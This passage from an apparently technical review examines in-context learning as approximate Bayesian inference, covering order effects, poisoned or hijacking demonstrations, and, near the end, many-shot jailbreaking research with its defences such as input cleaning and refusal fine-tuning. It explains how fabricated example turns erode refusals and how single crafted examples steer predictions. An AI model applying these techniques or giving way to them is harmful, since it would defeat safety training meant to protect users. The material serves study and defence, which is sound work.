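Honest demonstrations restore most of a doubtful description's value because they show whether it fits. After 100 of them, the description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. Deliberately chosen demonstrations could presumably make the learner treat a correct instruction as irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues also found that pretrained language models underused very precise descriptions when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning enabled, most came close to the ideal predictor.

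### A scaling law with a prior in it

If models follow the odds calculation even roughly, it should predict how fast they learn from examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn it into a curve. In its simplest form, the expected probability of the next correct example after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

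P₊ is the probability of an example from the demonstrated task under that task, and P₋ is its probability under other tasks. ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors. The efficiency coefficient K lets an example count for more or less than one Bayesian update, since examples contain several tokens and differ in how informative they are. The derivation treats all examples as identical, so the curve describes average behaviour.

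For example, let P₊ be 0.8, P₋ 0.4 and K 1, with prior odds of one in a million. The probability of a correct next example is still 0.40 after ten examples, but rises to 0.60 after twenty and 0.80 after thirty. Someone who tested only the first ten would conclude the model was not learning. If K were ½, the same rise would take twice as many examples.

Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks of various depths on the kind of artificial language Xie and colleagues designed, with five latent tasks in equal proportions. They compared the Bayesian law with a power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. In one test they fitted each formula to the whole learning curve. In another they fitted it to the first 5% and predicted the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability, so lower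 is better.

| Formula | Small models, whole curve | Small models, extrapolation | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Seven large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 | 0.1599 |

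The Bayesian law extrapolates clearly better than the alternatives, but it describes whole curves from the small models slightly worse than they do. Its advantage in extrapolation depends on a simplification that makes many of the P₋ values equal. Without it, the law has far more constants to fit and extrapolates worse than any of the alternatives, with an error of 0.1820. The result therefore supports this simplified version of the law more than it supports Bayes' rule itself.

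The law's constants can be interpreted. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected for five equally common tasks, and K rose with the length of the examples. Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on text from one of the five tasks. Modest fine-tuning moved the fitted prior sharply towards that task but left the per-example probabilities largely unchanged. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. A network fine-tuned this way can still perform the disfavoured tasks when given enough examples of them.

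Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, had a different effect. It changed the per-example probabilities of all the tasks, including the favoured one, and every formula fitted worse as training went on. So the finding that training mainly changes the prior holds for light fine-tuning but not for every kind of post-training.

The seven large models were instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The logistic curve fitted each of the seven models slightly better than the Bayesian law did. The Bayesian law fitted better on average than the two power laws, but the difference was not statistically significant.

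Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted prior of unsafe behaviour, but the fitted posterior still levelled off near its maximum once the prompt contained enough unsafe examples. The odds calculation predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. A formula with no prior describes the large models at least as well, so the "prior" is only a constant in one of several adequate curves. Arora and colleagues say that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

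### Forcing any answer with one example

So far the chooser has needed many plausible examples. Some learners give way to a single implausible one.

A learner can use least squares, the usual way to fit a line, to fit a line through the origin to the examples (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8). The fitted slope is Σxy/Σx² = 60/30 = 2, so the learner predicts y = 10 at x = 5. An attacker who wants the prediction to be −100 can replace (4, 8) with (4, −157). This changes Σxy to 28 − 628 = −600 and the slope to −600/30 = −20, so the prediction becomes −100. The attacker can reach any other target the same way, because the prediction changes linearly with the label they control.

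Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, prove that a one-layer linear transformer, a simplified network whose attention lacks the usual nonlinearity, has the same weakness. When trained on regression tasks, it learns to take one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context, which means it adjusts an initial guess once in the direction that reduces the error. Its prediction is a sum with one term per example, so an attacker can set one term to give the total any desired value. The attacker can draw an ordinary input and compute the label, or take any nonzero label and compute the input, so one half of the fake example can look entirely normal.

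Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the learned algorithm, which cannot find and remove outliers. They then attacked eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers. No such formula exists for these networks, so they used gradients to search for damaging values. Each prompt contained 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. Changing one example's input was enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while attacks on labels alone generally had to change several.

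Least squares gives the Bayesian answer for a flat prior and Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a label 165 units from the true line is practically impossible, so the fitted line moves towards it. The result changes if the likelihood allows for junk labels. Suppose each example has a 1% chance of being junk, with a label anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. With a slope of 2, only one example has to be junk, whereas with the slope that passes through the attacker's point, the other three do. The data are about six billion times as probable under the slope of 2, so the prediction stays near 10.

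### Training a network to ignore bad examples

Training may produce something similar to a junk term in a transformer, although nobody can write one in directly. Anwar and colleagues trained networks on attacked prompts, recomputing the attacks as the network changed. Networks trained against three corrupted examples became much more robust to seven. Adding 100,000 steps of this training to an ordinarily trained network worked about as well as using it from the start for 500,000 steps. Accuracy on clean prompts fell only slightly if the attacks changed inputs, and somewhat more if they changed labels.

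Longer contexts helped against a fixed number of corrupted examples but not against a fixed proportion. Adding layers did not consistently help. Linear regression is a simple task, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to language.

The attacks also give evidence about what the networks compute, because an attack designed for one learner should work on another that runs the same algorithm. Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones, even when those differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks derived from one-step gradient descent disrupted the GPT-2-style networks but did not produce the intended answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between these networks and least squares.

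Earlier work had suggested that transformers trained on this task implement gradient descent or least squares, because their predictions match those methods on ordinary prompts. The attacks show that the predictions differ on unusual prompts. Least squares also gives the exact Bayesian answer here, because the labels have no noise and there are more examples than coefficients. So a network can match the Bayesian answer on the prompts it was trained for and compute something else under attack. The test does not show what it computes instead, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the large networks run different algorithms or different versions of one.

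*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares a one-layer linear transformer with a one-layer Mamba, a type of network that adds a gate controlling how much each example contributes. Corrupted examples contain an extra pattern and may have any label. In a poisoned sentiment task, for example, every review that mentions James Bond might be labelled positive. The paper's guarantee for the transformer requires fewer than half the examples to be corrupted. Mamba can tolerate corruption in nearly all of them, provided that it saw enough corrupted examples in training and that the new patterns overlap with those it saw then.

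In simulations with 60% of the training examples corrupted, Mamba's error stayed below 1% until about 80% of the test examples were corrupted. The gate learns to shut out examples that contain the telltale pattern, so it has roughly the same role as the junk term above. But it also favours examples near the end of the prompt, so an attacker can benefit from choosing the order of the examples. On real film reviews with 75% of the examples corrupted, Mamba's accuracy was 74.1% with the bad examples placed first and 72.0% with them placed last. The linear transformer stayed near 70% in both cases. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker whose examples have no telltale pattern.

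Robustness learned in training can carry over to new tasks, at least in one related setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter the final question within a fixed distance but cannot change the demonstrations. A deep enough linear transformer trained on such attacks approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack, including on tasks it never saw in training. Ordinary training cannot reach that level even with unlimited data. The robust network needs more demonstrations, however, and can be less accurate on unaltered questions.

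### True examples that mislead

Filtering out outliers doesn't help if the examples are true and look ordinary. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a failure of GPT-2. The model correctly completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis", but switches to "basketball" if the prompt first states repeatedly that Nadal is not good at basketball. The switch takes two repetitions in the 12-layer version, eight in the 24-layer version and eleven in the 36-layer version.

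Their theory replaces the sentences with points that a straight boundary divides into two classes. The attacker takes the point that the model has to classify, moves it to the boundary, gives it the label of the other side, and repeats this example N times. The label is correct in the limit, since a point just across the boundary really does belong to the other class. The model starts with a good guess about the boundary from training, and each of its L layers takes one gradient step on the examples. For a network trained on contexts of n examples in d dimensions, the error is at most

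c₁ − c₂(1 − Θ(Nd/nL))^L

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and Θ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The bound rises with the number of hijacking examples and falls with depth and with the length of the training contexts. In simulations, accuracy fell towards 50% as the hijacking examples accumulated, more slowly in deeper networks.

Depth helps because many small steps overshoot less than a few large ones, but the benefit levels off quickly. If the hidden factors equal 1 and Nd/n is ½, the term in brackets, raised to the power L, is 0.50 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61 at any depth. Within this theory, depth alone can't make a network immune. The larger gains among the GPT-2 models may have other causes, since those models also differ in width.

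Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, do find a benefit from size. They bound the error of a linear transformer when an adversary shifts the distribution from which tasks are drawn. The shift that the bound tolerates grows with the square root of the size of each attention head, and simulations came close to this rate. Anwar and colleagues found that depth brought no consistent improvement, but the two results are compatible because their adversary plants false examples instead of making the task unusual.

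### Selection without an adversary

Developers often try several sets of examples and keep the one that scores best. The chosen examples can lead the model to wrong answers, and their score can overstate real performance. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) shows that the expected overstatement is at most √(κ/(2k)), where κ measures how much information about the available data went into the choice and k is the number of examples averaged in the score, each with an error between 0 and 1. When the choice is among M fixed prompts, κ is at most ln M.

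A developer who tests 64 prompts on the same 100 examples should therefore expect the winning prompt's score to be inflated by at most about 14 percentage points. In general, this limit can't be tightened much, because Li and Long also construct cases where the gap is of the same order. Repeated rounds of editing and retesting increase κ. Testing the final prompt on fresh examples avoids the problem, as long as nobody then uses the result to revise the prompt. The bound applies only to the score's error, and the chosen prompt may still be the best one available.

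### Too much trust, or the wrong likelihood

The even numbers and the label of −157 exploit different faults, and fixing one does little to fix the other. With the even numbers, the learner's mistake is to treat thirty selected examples as thirty independent draws. Filtering out outliers wouldn't help, because each even number is a normal example. With the label of −157, least squares fails because its noise model doesn't allow for grossly wrong labels, and a stronger prior barely helps. If the learner starts with a belief that the slope is 2, equivalent to more than three times the evidence in the four examples, the attacker needs a label of −707 instead of −157.

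A learner can protect itself against selected examples by allowing for the possibility that someone chose them deliberately. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability, under the intended task, to someone having picked the numbers to look like the unwanted task. Any run of even numbers is then at least 1% as probable under the intended task as under the unwanted one. The likelihood ratio in favor of the unwanted task therefore can't exceed 100, however long the context grows, and the odds of the unwanted task never rise above one in ten thousand.

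The same cap applies to an honest user who wants even numbers and supplies hundreds of them. Much of the usefulness of in-context learning comes from tasks that were unlikely beforehand, and a learner that discounts its examples because they might be adversarial will learn those tasks slowly or never. To avoid this, it would need separate evidence of what the user wants that whoever chose the examples can't forge, such as an instruction in a part of the context that only the developer can write.

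## Tests against known random sources: does order change the prediction?

Researchers measure how closely a general-purpose language model resembles an ideal Bayesian learner by using a source whose correct prediction they can compute. For example, they put the results of 50 coin flips into the context and compare the model's probability of heads on the next flip with the Bayesian answer, which is the same for every order of the flips. They can then reshuffle the flips and check whether the model's forecast changes. They can also have the model generate more flips and check whether its average forecast drifts, which tests the martingale property.

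### Letting the model continue the sequence

Falck and colleagues ran the first systematic martingale test in 2024, with three artificial sources. The first was a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third was a list of imaginary patients, written out in words. Half had a symptom, and the probability of having a disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4.

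Falck and colleagues had each model read real observations and then generate more, and repeated this many times. One statistic measured how far the average of the generated items shifted between the early and late parts of the sequence. A second multiplied each generated item by the difference between two later ones. This product should average zero, because no item should predict a later change. They ran an exact Bayesian predictor through the same procedure and counted a model as failing if its statistic fell outside that predictor's 95% confidence interval.

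Given 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed at biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. Given 100 real numbers from the normal distribution with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed clearly when generating 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient data. On the coins, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that the later models may do worse because of instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

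A third statistic measured the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias, using the spread of the estimates computed from its generated sequences. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread roughly halves each time the number of real flips quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also too confident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

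Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on short sequences are better evidence for this than the drift on long ones, because any approximate system will eventually make an error. If each generated item has a 1% chance of ruining the sequence, 22% of 25-item sequences and 63% of 100-item sequences will go wrong. Falck and colleagues make the same point in general terms, so they kept most sequences short and removed outliers. For the company that wants a model to fill in missing patients, it hardly matters whether the model is bad at inference or at simulation, because the averages are off either way.

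### Drift that levels off

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly within one context, and they recorded the exact probability of each option at every step. The average forecast shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

This is nearly the reverse of the coin results, where short sequences were mostly fine and long ones drifted. The difference is probably because the models in the coin test were given 50 real flips before they generated anything. Llama was given only the question, so its own first few answers made up most of the evidence about what should come next.

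A model can level off at a worse answer. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long sequence of repetitions. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers removed most of the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

### What an arbitrary order costs

The main reply to the martingale test accepts its result and disputes its importance. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that transformers are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They argue that one should ask how much log loss the order effects cost. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, which ignores order. Let q(order) be the model's prediction after one particular order, and let q(average) be the mean of its predictions over all the orders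 under consideration. Measuring excess loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they prove that

average of KL(b ‖ q(order)) = KL(b ‖ q(average)) + J, where J ≥ 0

The expected excess loss of a single ordering equals the excess loss of the order-averaged prediction plus a gap J. This gap is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero if the model ignores order.

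After ten flips with seven heads, the Bayesian probability of heads is 67%. A hypothetical model that predicts 50% for half of the possible orders and 80% for the other half has an average excess loss of 0.076 bits. Averaging its predictions over all orders gives 65%, which has an excess loss of only 0.001 bits, so the remaining 0.075 bits come from using one arbitrary order.

Chlon and colleagues measured the excess for two Qwen2.5 models, after mixing 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction so that no outcome had zero probability. With 256 observations of a coin, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7B model and 0.011 bits for the 14B model. Averaging over orders reduced the distance from the Bayesian prediction to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, though they computed this distance with the two distributions swapped. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from order.

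The forecasts' closeness to the Bayesian answer means little if they are just as close to the answer from a cruder method. The obvious comparison is maximum likelihood, which uses the observed frequency as the forecast. After seven heads in ten flips, it gives heads a probability of 70% instead of the Bayesian 67%, and after four heads in four flips, it gives tails a probability of zero. The table shows, in bits, how far the order-averaged forecasts were from the Bayesian answer and how much further they were from the maximum-likelihood one.

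| Flips seen | 7B: distance from Bayes | 7B: extra distance from maximum likelihood | 14B: extra distance from maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.147 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After four flips, the models are clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast. By 256 flips, where Chlon and colleagues report their main figures, the two methods give almost the same forecast, so the test can't distinguish them. The models are also about as close to Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count, but that rule gives the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior.

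### Small average losses and single decisions

Even an excess as small as 0.020 bits leaves room for large swings in the prediction. On a fair coin, a model would lose this much if it gave heads a probability of 58% after half of the orders and 42% after the other half. Its forecast averaged over all orders would be exactly right, but anyone who used the model once to decide whether heads was more likely than tails would get an answer that depended entirely on the order in which the flips were listed.

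The excess log loss for some orders is also well above the average. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin flips and found an excess of about 0.002 bits per flip averaged over orders, but between 0.005 and 0.010 bits for the worst order they sampled. A constant excess accumulates. At 0.020 bits per prediction, a model's total log loss over 1,000 predictions is 20 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, about as much as the log-loss bound allows for a task with a prior of one in a million.

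The log loss due to order sensitivity also varies a great deal outside coin data. On 1,200 exam questions with eight demonstrations each, averaging Qwen2.5 7B's predictions over 16 orders lowered its log loss by only 0.002 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Still, for 40 of those questions the averaged prediction was wrong although at least one order gave the right answer. Chlon and colleagues also shuffled passages of evidence in 3,059 factual questions. There, averaging lowered log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.010 for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

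Falck and colleagues have ruled out exact Bayesian prediction for the models they tested, and Chlon and colleagues have shown that two open models predict coin flips nearly as well as the exact rule would. These results are compatible. But the reply by Chlon and colleagues doesn't cover the clinical trial that motivated the original test. All the flips in their contexts came from outside the model, while the company's model fills its context with patients it has made up. A model that is accurate on outside data can still drift when it predicts from its own output.

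### The order of demonstrations

Researchers knew about order effects in ordinary prompts well before these tests. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Lu and colleagues that reordering the same demonstrations could change accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15% in either direction.

The order of demonstrations still affects accuracy in newer models. *Order Matters* (2025) compared two kinds of change to a prompt in 15 models: shuffling a fixed set of demonstrations, and replacing the set with another. The standard deviation in accuracy was 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points for shuffling and 1.5 to 3.9 points for replacement. For GPT-5 Nano, shuffling mattered slightly more (2.3 points against 2.0). A developer who chooses demonstrations carefully but orders them arbitrarily has therefore addressed only about half of the variation.

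*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tried five random orders of each set of demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, accuracy depended less on order in classification tasks, but more in reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes a worked solution. The classification result is what we would expect if the model roughly counts evidence. The reasoning result suggests that the model uses worked solutions differently, perhaps building on earlier ones when it reads later ones, which would make their order matter.

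### Discounting old observations

Order may affect predictions because models give recent observations more weight. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, describe this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Before each update, the predictor raises its current posterior to the power γ, which flattens it, so an observation k steps old has a weight of γᵏ. When γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

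With a factor of 0.95, the weights of all past flips add up to at most

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

so the predictor has an effective memory of about 20 observations, however long the context is. A flip from 14 steps back counts half as much as the latest one. On a fair coin, the forecast keeps wandering around 50% with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, even after 10,000 flips. Equal weighting would by then have reduced this to half a point.

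Zhang and colleagues fitted the factor to base and instruction-tuned versions of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B). In one task, a loaded die changed its favoured face halfway through 100 rolls. In the other, the mean of a normal distribution jumped from 2 to −2. Every fitted factor was below 1. Gupta, Corona and colleagues had earlier fitted the factor for a coin whose probability of heads fell from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). The last column below shows the effective memory calculated from their factors, 1/(1 − γ).

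| Model | Fitted factor | Effective memory (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

These numbers shouldn't be read as fixed memory lengths. All the sequences contained a change, and a learner that correctly noticed it would also stop relying on the older data, which would push the fitted factor below 1. Gupta and colleagues also found that forecasts for unchanging coins kept getting closer to the true bias as the number of flips in the context rose towards 100, which could not happen if the predictor remembered only two flips.

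The two papers also differ on the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found almost no relation between how much attention Llama 3.1 8B gave a stretch of flips and how accurate its estimate was. Zhang and colleagues report that the same model, tested on the die, followed the discounted rule much more closely when it gave more attention to the past (a correlation of −0.85 between attention and error).

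A predictor can discount earlier flips heavily and still have a low average loss. On a fair coin, a predictor with a discount factor of 0.94 effectively uses about 17 of 256 flips, and its loss exceeds the Bayesian loss by about 0.020 bits, the same excess that Chlon and colleagues measured for the 7B model. This doesn't show that Qwen2.5 works this way, but a model with such a small excess loss could still be ignoring most of its context.

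*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of coins whose bias never changed. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished better between coins with different biases, but their predictions frequently moved towards 0% or 100% when the Bayesian forecast was still moderate. Discounting alone can't explain this overshoot, because a discounted average is noisy but centred on the true bias.

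### When forgetting is right

Equal weighting is a mistake if the source changes. At the end of Gupta and colleagues' 100 flips, a predictor that weights them all equally still gives heads a probability of about 50%, while one with a factor of 0.95 gives about 29%. However, the second predictor's estimate never stops fluctuating by 8 points, even on a coin that never changes. A better predictor would vary the factor, keeping all the data while they look stable and dropping the old part once there is evidence of a change, as the exact Bayesian rule for changing sources does.

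Transformers don't necessarily forget early evidence. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from random sources that never changed, and compared them with the exact Bayesian predictor for those sources. The largest networks came within 0.01 bits per token of that predictor. When the source was then changed after 256 tokens without any signal, the networks adapted as slowly as the Bayesian predictor, which still assumed a fixed source. At token 1,024, a change to both parts of the source still added 0.350 bits per prediction to the network's loss, compared with a predicted 0.345.

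So these networks learned from their training sources how much weight to give old data. Large language models probably learn to discount older data in a similar way, since the latest sentences of a document are usually more useful for predicting the next one than its opening is. Discounting would then be reasonable for documents but cause errors on a list of coin flips. It could also cause errors in a long agent run if the most important line, such as the user's instruction, is the oldest.

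### Training models to ignore order

If order carries no information, a developer can train a model to ignore it. Ye and Namkoong compared three methods on small transformers. One shuffles the training data, another adds a penalty for predictions that break exchangeability, and a third changes the mask that determines which earlier items the network can use at each position. Changing the mask worked best, and it improved the network's uncertainty estimates while using 41 times fewer parameters. But this method suits items of fixed size, unlike documents, which vary in length.

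Kim and colleagues instead used training to counter the early drift in their multiple-choice test. Their loss function pushes the model's forecast for its next answer towards its average forecast a few answers later. This greatly reduced the drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, with little change in accuracy. It did not consistently improve calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies), because the training makes the model's forecasts more consistent with each other without comparing its answers to the correct ones.

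Removing order information from a model after training is riskier. Chlon and colleagues restarted Qwen2.5 7B's position numbers at the beginning of each demonstration. The model's sensitivity to order fell by a factor of 21, but its log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a control task where the first demonstration had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

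Ideally, a model would use order only when it matters, and there is some evidence that training can achieve this. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In two of the experiments, they then shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. The trained models' predictions barely changed in the experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the triplets were independent of one another. The predictions did change in the experiment where people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and each offer depended on the previous answer.

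This is the right pattern, but Oh and Gobet had only one experiment of each kind. A model could also pass the odd-one-out test by ignoring earlier trials, since someone's view of three objects may reveal little about their view of another three. The payment experiment shows that the models reacted to an impossible sequence of offers, but not that they use the real sequence correctly.

Feder and Urbanke provide a sharper test, because they could calculate how much order should improve prediction. They compared a network trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled copies. For one source in which each token depended on the previous one, order improved the network's predictions by 0.263 bits after 64 tokens and the Bayesian predictor's by 0.262 bits. When the tokens were independent, looking for patterns in their order made both predictors slightly worse. However, the networks had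 at most 26 million parameters and had trained on exactly this family of sources.

### From coin flips to transcripts

None of these measurements applies directly to an agent's transcript. Nobody can compute the correct Bayesian probability of the next command in a debugging session, so there is no baseline for excess loss. Chlon and colleagues' decomposition also requires orderings that leave the task unchanged. Retrieved documents may allow this, but reordering edits and test results changes the task, and averaging over shuffled versions would mix the real history with ones that could never have happened.

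In the reshuffling tests, all the data come from outside the model, which only forecasts. Samanta and colleagues gave models the same coin flips either in a single prompt or one per turn, with the model's replies left in the context. The smaller models' forecasts differed visibly between the two formats, while the larger models' forecasts differed less. Both the format and the presence of replies changed, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference.

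One coherence test does apply to ordered data. The experimenter asks a model for the probability that the tests will pass at the end of a run, has it simulate the next twenty steps many times, and asks again after each simulation. If the model is a coherent forecaster, the average of the later answers equals the first answer, whether or not order matters, because every answer is about the same event. But an agent that treats its own guesses as evidence can pass this test, just as it can pass the martingale test.

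## Demonstration experiments on large language models

Developers train deployed models to refuse harmful requests, so refusals are a convenient way to test the effect of demonstrations. Researchers show the model examples of compliance with such requests and measure how many it takes to make the model comply again.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that hundreds of examples of unwanted behaviour could make the most widely used models of the time less likely to refuse, and that the effect followed a power law in the number of examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, adds that a handful of examples usually failed, that learning on harmless tasks followed a similar power law, and that larger models often needed fewer examples. This suggests that ordinary in-context learning causes the effect, since larger models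 also tend to be better at learning from examples.

### Raising the curve or flattening it

The power law describes the log loss that the model assigns to an unwanted reply. If L(n) is this loss after n examples, then

L(n) = C · n^(−s), or log L(n) = log C − s · log n

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −s. A defence can raise the line or flatten it. If C is 2, s is ½, and the model starts to give unwanted replies once the loss falls to 0.2, it takes 100 examples to reach that point. Doubling C raises the number to 400, while halving s raises it to 10,000. If the slope is zero, the loss never falls to 0.2, however many examples are given.

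In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged, so the model still failed once the prompt was long enough. This protection helps little if context windows grow quickly, and Anthropic notes that they went from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million in some models by April 2024. Methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model reads it worked better, and one cut the rate of harmful replies from 61% to 2%.

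Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, tested two defences on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got a different result. The first, input cleaning, strips a user's text of the special markers that separate speakers' turns, so that an invented conversation looks less like a real one. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and long runs of bad examples that ended in a proper reply.

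The table shows the slope under each defence, with the intercept in brackets. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the loss each time the number of examples doubles, so a negative slope means more examples make the unwanted reply more likely.

| Test set | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 (0.05) | −0.011 (0.10) | −0.013 (0.10) |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 (0.18) | 0.010 (0.16) | 0.003 (0.21) |
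| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 (0.19) | 0.002 (0.16) | 0.001 (0.18) |
| Insults to the user | −0.013 (0.37) | 0.001 (0.35) | 0.005 (0.37) |

Input cleaning flattened the slope for all three sets of harmful requests but left it at −0.013 for insults. Fine-tuning flattened it further, to about zero or slightly above in three of the four sets. Two of those three sets came from sources not used in fine-tuning.

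The replies changed too. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the original model replied acceptably in 3% or 4% of cases, depending on which of two AI judges rated the replies. Input cleaning raised this to 27% or 46%, and fine-tuning to 97% or 100%. Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because such a small model couldn't make sense of the unfamiliar markers in the invented conversation, in which case cleaning would protect a larger model less.

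Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their training data, which included cleaned prompts as well as ordinary ones. But their prompts were also much shorter, with at most 8,192 tokens and 48 examples, while Anil and colleagues used hundreds of examples. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative even after fine-tuning, and they project that failures would begin at about 256 examples.

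In the odds calculation, a lower prior only delays the unwanted task from taking over. A slope of zero corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, so the examples no longer count as evidence. The fine-tuned model still learned an unrelated task (labelling digits as odd or even) from examples as well as it had before fine-tuning, so it had learned to discount one kind of demonstration without losing in-context learning in general. Its style became somewhat worse. In long ordinary conversations, the AI judges preferred the original model's replies in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%.

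### How suddenly behaviour changes

The average loss falls smoothly, but replies can change abruptly. In the belief dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, the probability of a behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. If the odds start at one in a thousand and the log odds rise by the square root of the number of examples, the probability is 2% after 10 examples, 13% after 25 and 89% after 81.

Steering the model's activations shifts this curve sideways. Near the crossover point, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can flip the behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and tried a task in which the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had swapped meanings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

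These results all come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The formula also allows only for a model that has adopted the persona or one that has not. It does not cover a model that infers from a long list of bad examples that someone is trying to manipulate it.

### Position and mixture in later models

The erosion persists in some later models, at lower rates. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of bad examples from 32 to 256 in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

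With 32 bad examples and no refusal in the context, 63.5% of harmful requests succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a single example of a refusal at the start of the context lowered this to 58.0%, and adding it in the middle lowered it to 42.5%. Adding it at the end, after the request itself, lowered it to 4.2%.

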